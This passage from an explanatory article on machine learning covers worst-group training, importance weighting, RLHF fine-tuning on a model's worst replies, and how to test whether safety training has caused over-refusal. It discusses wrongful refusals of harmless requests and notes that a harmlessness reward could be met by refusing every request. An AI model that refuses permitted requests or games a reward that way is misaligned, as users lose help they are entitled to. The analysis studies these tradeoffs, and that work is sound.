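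Comparisons within a row can exaggerate the benefit, because early stopping also made the ordinary model much worse on its worst group. A developer would more likely compare the ordinary model in its standard setting with the best model trained for worst-group accuracy. For the faces, average accuracy falls by 3.0 points and worst-group accuracy rises from 41.1% to 88.3%. For the birds, the strong penalty brings a smaller loss of 0.7 points on average and raises worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 84.6%.

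Small groups are also easy to memorise. In the birds model with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This gives more weight in training to small groups, whose training losses are the least reliable guide to their test losses.

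### When the emphasis has no effect

With standard settings on the face images, worst-group training barely changed average accuracy and left accuracy in the worst group at 41.1%. The networks trained with and without it had both classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. Almost no loss remained in any group, so it hardly mattered which one the training emphasised. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in the worst group under standard settings on any task, but their own figures for the birds show a rise of 17 points.

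The same thing happens to fixed weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trace it to the way training continues after a network has separated the classes. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the training data contain one failure at $x=1$ and one ordinary case at $x=-1$, and the model's log-odds of failure are $s(x-b)$. The boundary $b$ is where the forecast passes 50%, and $s$ is how steeply the forecast rises. If the failure counts $c$ times, the total log score is roughly

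$$c\,e^{-s(1-b)}+e^{-s(1+b)}$$

once the model classifies both cases confidently. For a given $s$, this is lowest at

$$b=-\frac{\log c}{2s}.$$

A weight of 256 moves the boundary to about −0.55 when $s=5$, so the model predicts failure over a much wider range. But a steeper curve always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing $s$. At $s=50$ the boundary is at −0.055, and at $s=500$ it is practically at the midpoint. The weight still multiplies the loss, but it no longer affects which cases the model classifies as failures.

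Byrd and Lipton tested this on real data by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the labels. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, close to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting values. A language network that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning showed the same pattern.

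A penalty on large parameters restored some of the weight's effect, as expected from the example, because it stops $s$ from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. When the penalty is used, the strength of the emphasis depends on both the penalty and the weight, so a developer cannot easily tell how much difference doubling the weight will make.

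Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave the finding a theoretical basis in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with consistent results. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still affect how well a network performs on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps.

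The mechanism applies only to networks that can fit their training labels almost perfectly. The weights clearly still affected the Dutch wind networks, which became less accurate under a sharp weight. The mechanism probably also matters less for language models trained by reinforcement learning, because they keep generating new replies instead of fitting fixed labels, and a penalty usually keeps them close to the original model.

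### Language models trained on their worst replies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each reply. Training raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Excellent replies can therefore offset a few terrible ones.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) updated the model only on the lowest-graded replies in each batch. A model trained this way from the start would have too few successful examples to learn what a good reply looks like, so they began with whole batches and gradually reduced the share to the worst fraction $\alpha$.

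In one task, the model received the start of a film review and had to continue it positively. The table gives the average sentiment score on the most negative prompts, where higher is better, and the perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews, where lower is better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average log score per word.

| Model | Training | Sentiment, most negative prompts | Perplexity |
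|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | Supervised only | −2.47 | 39.6 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 | Worst replies | −0.44 | 47.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Ordinary RLHF | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J | Worst replies | −1.11 | 23.0 |

Training GPT-2 on its worst replies raised the log score per word, where higher is worse, by 0.07 compared with ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF had already raised it by 0.11 compared with supervised training, so most of the deterioration came from reinforcement learning itself. The sentiment gain for GPT-2 is uncertain because its results varied by 0.4 to 0.5 across three training runs. The GPT-J results come from a single run.

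Emphasising bad replies did not lower the average grade. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their model beat ordinary RLHF over all prompts, with the advantage concentrated on the riskiest ones. When they reduced $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, GPT-2's average grade over 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but its perplexity also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. The model had therefore become worse at predicting ordinary text, which the reward did not measure. Readers may not have minded, because the replies were about as varied as before and did not become shorter.

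A similar method also reduced toxic continuations on two sets of internet comments and web text. On the riskiest prompts, the non-toxicity score (higher is better) rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on the first set and from 2.56 to 2.83 on the second.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues with several values of $\alpha$ and measured CVaR over 64 replies to each prompt. They scored replies for harmlessness in the harmful-request task, by minus a classifier's probability that they were toxic in the toxicity task, and by the probability that they were positive in the review task. The table compares two versions of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Higher values are better throughout.

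| Task | Replies scored | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmful requests | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Toxic prompts | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Toxic prompts | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Only the film reviews show a trade-off. On harmful requests, the model trained on its worst 10% of replies did better than the model trained on its worst 90%, even when both were judged on their worst 80%. The model trained on the worst 90% should have had the advantage there, but it had probably not reached the best parameters for its own loss. The reward for this task measures only harmfulness, so a model could also score well by refusing every request.

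The drop in score on film reviews may be much smaller than it looks. The score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so if the worst 20% of replies average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, even if all the others are perfect. The table gives 0.89. Sampling new replies for each measure might explain part of the difference. Using 0.82 instead of 0.89 would reduce the drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

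The results for larger models raise a more serious doubt. Liu and colleagues trained each model at five values of $\alpha$ and scored each version at four levels on three tasks, which gives 20 scores per task for each model. Every score for Pythia-2.8B is higher than the corresponding score for the 70-million-parameter model by exactly 0.05 on harmful requests, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxic prompts. Separately trained models should not differ by the same amount on every score in a task. Unless someone can explain or reproduce these figures, they are weak evidence for or against a trade-off.

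Liu and colleagues' own method trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can choose the emphasis for each application without retraining. This would be as convenient as averaging two wind forecasts, where the weight $\lambda$ can be changed afterwards.

### A stricter cut-off or a worse model

Safety training can make a model carry out fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. The training may have only made the cut-off for refusing stricter, or it may have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

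Suppose a safety classifier gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. Scores for harmless and harmful requests are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The distributions overlap, so lowering the cut-off to stop more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones.

| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
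|---|---:|---:|
| Original, cut-off at 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Original, cut-off at 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Original, cut-off at 0.67 | 9% | 25% |
| Retrained system P | 16% | 25% |
| Retrained system Q | 16% | 7% |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 1.0 prevents about 150 harmful replies per million requests and adds about 92,000 refusals of harmless requests, or over 600 for each harmful reply prevented. This may still be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough. The extra refusals come from the overlap between the distributions and do not show that training has damaged anything.

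System P is worse than the original at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It answers about half as many harmful requests as the original does at a cut-off of 1.5, but if the original's cut-off were set to refuse 25% of harmless requests, as System P does, it would answer only 9% of harmful ones, fewer than System P. System Q is better than the original because it answers fewer harmful requests at the same rate of harmless refusals. Comparing either system with the original at only one cut-off would not show whether it had become better or worse at telling the requests apart.

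To compare the two systems fairly, a tester therefore has to adjust the original system's cut-off until it refuses as many harmless requests as the retrained system, and then compare how often each complies with harmful ones. If a chat model has no explicit cut-off, the tester could make it refuse whenever its probability of beginning a refusal passes a chosen level. Sagawa and colleagues give accuracies at a single cut-off, so their figures don't show how much of the worst-group gain a different cut-off could have produced.

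The same test would show whether class weights or tilting had improved a classifier more than lowering its cut-off could. It also works for a classifier trained on a tail-weighted proper score, because that score can improve the classifier only by changing how it separates cases.

Some damage does not appear in refusal rates. For example, changing the cut-off could not have repaired the collapsed replies in Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on toxic prompts. The higher perplexity in the GPT-2 experiment is also a change in the model itself, although a much milder one. A separate safety classifier avoids such damage because the requests it lets through reach an unchanged model. Its only drawbacks in ordinary use are wrongful refusals and extra computing.

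Harmful compliance becomes harder to measure as it gets rarer. A tester needs about 2,300 harmful requests per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system that answers 1% of them and one that answers 2%. Harmless requests are far easier to collect, so testers may clearly see a small increase in wrongful refusals while the safety gain is still uncertain.
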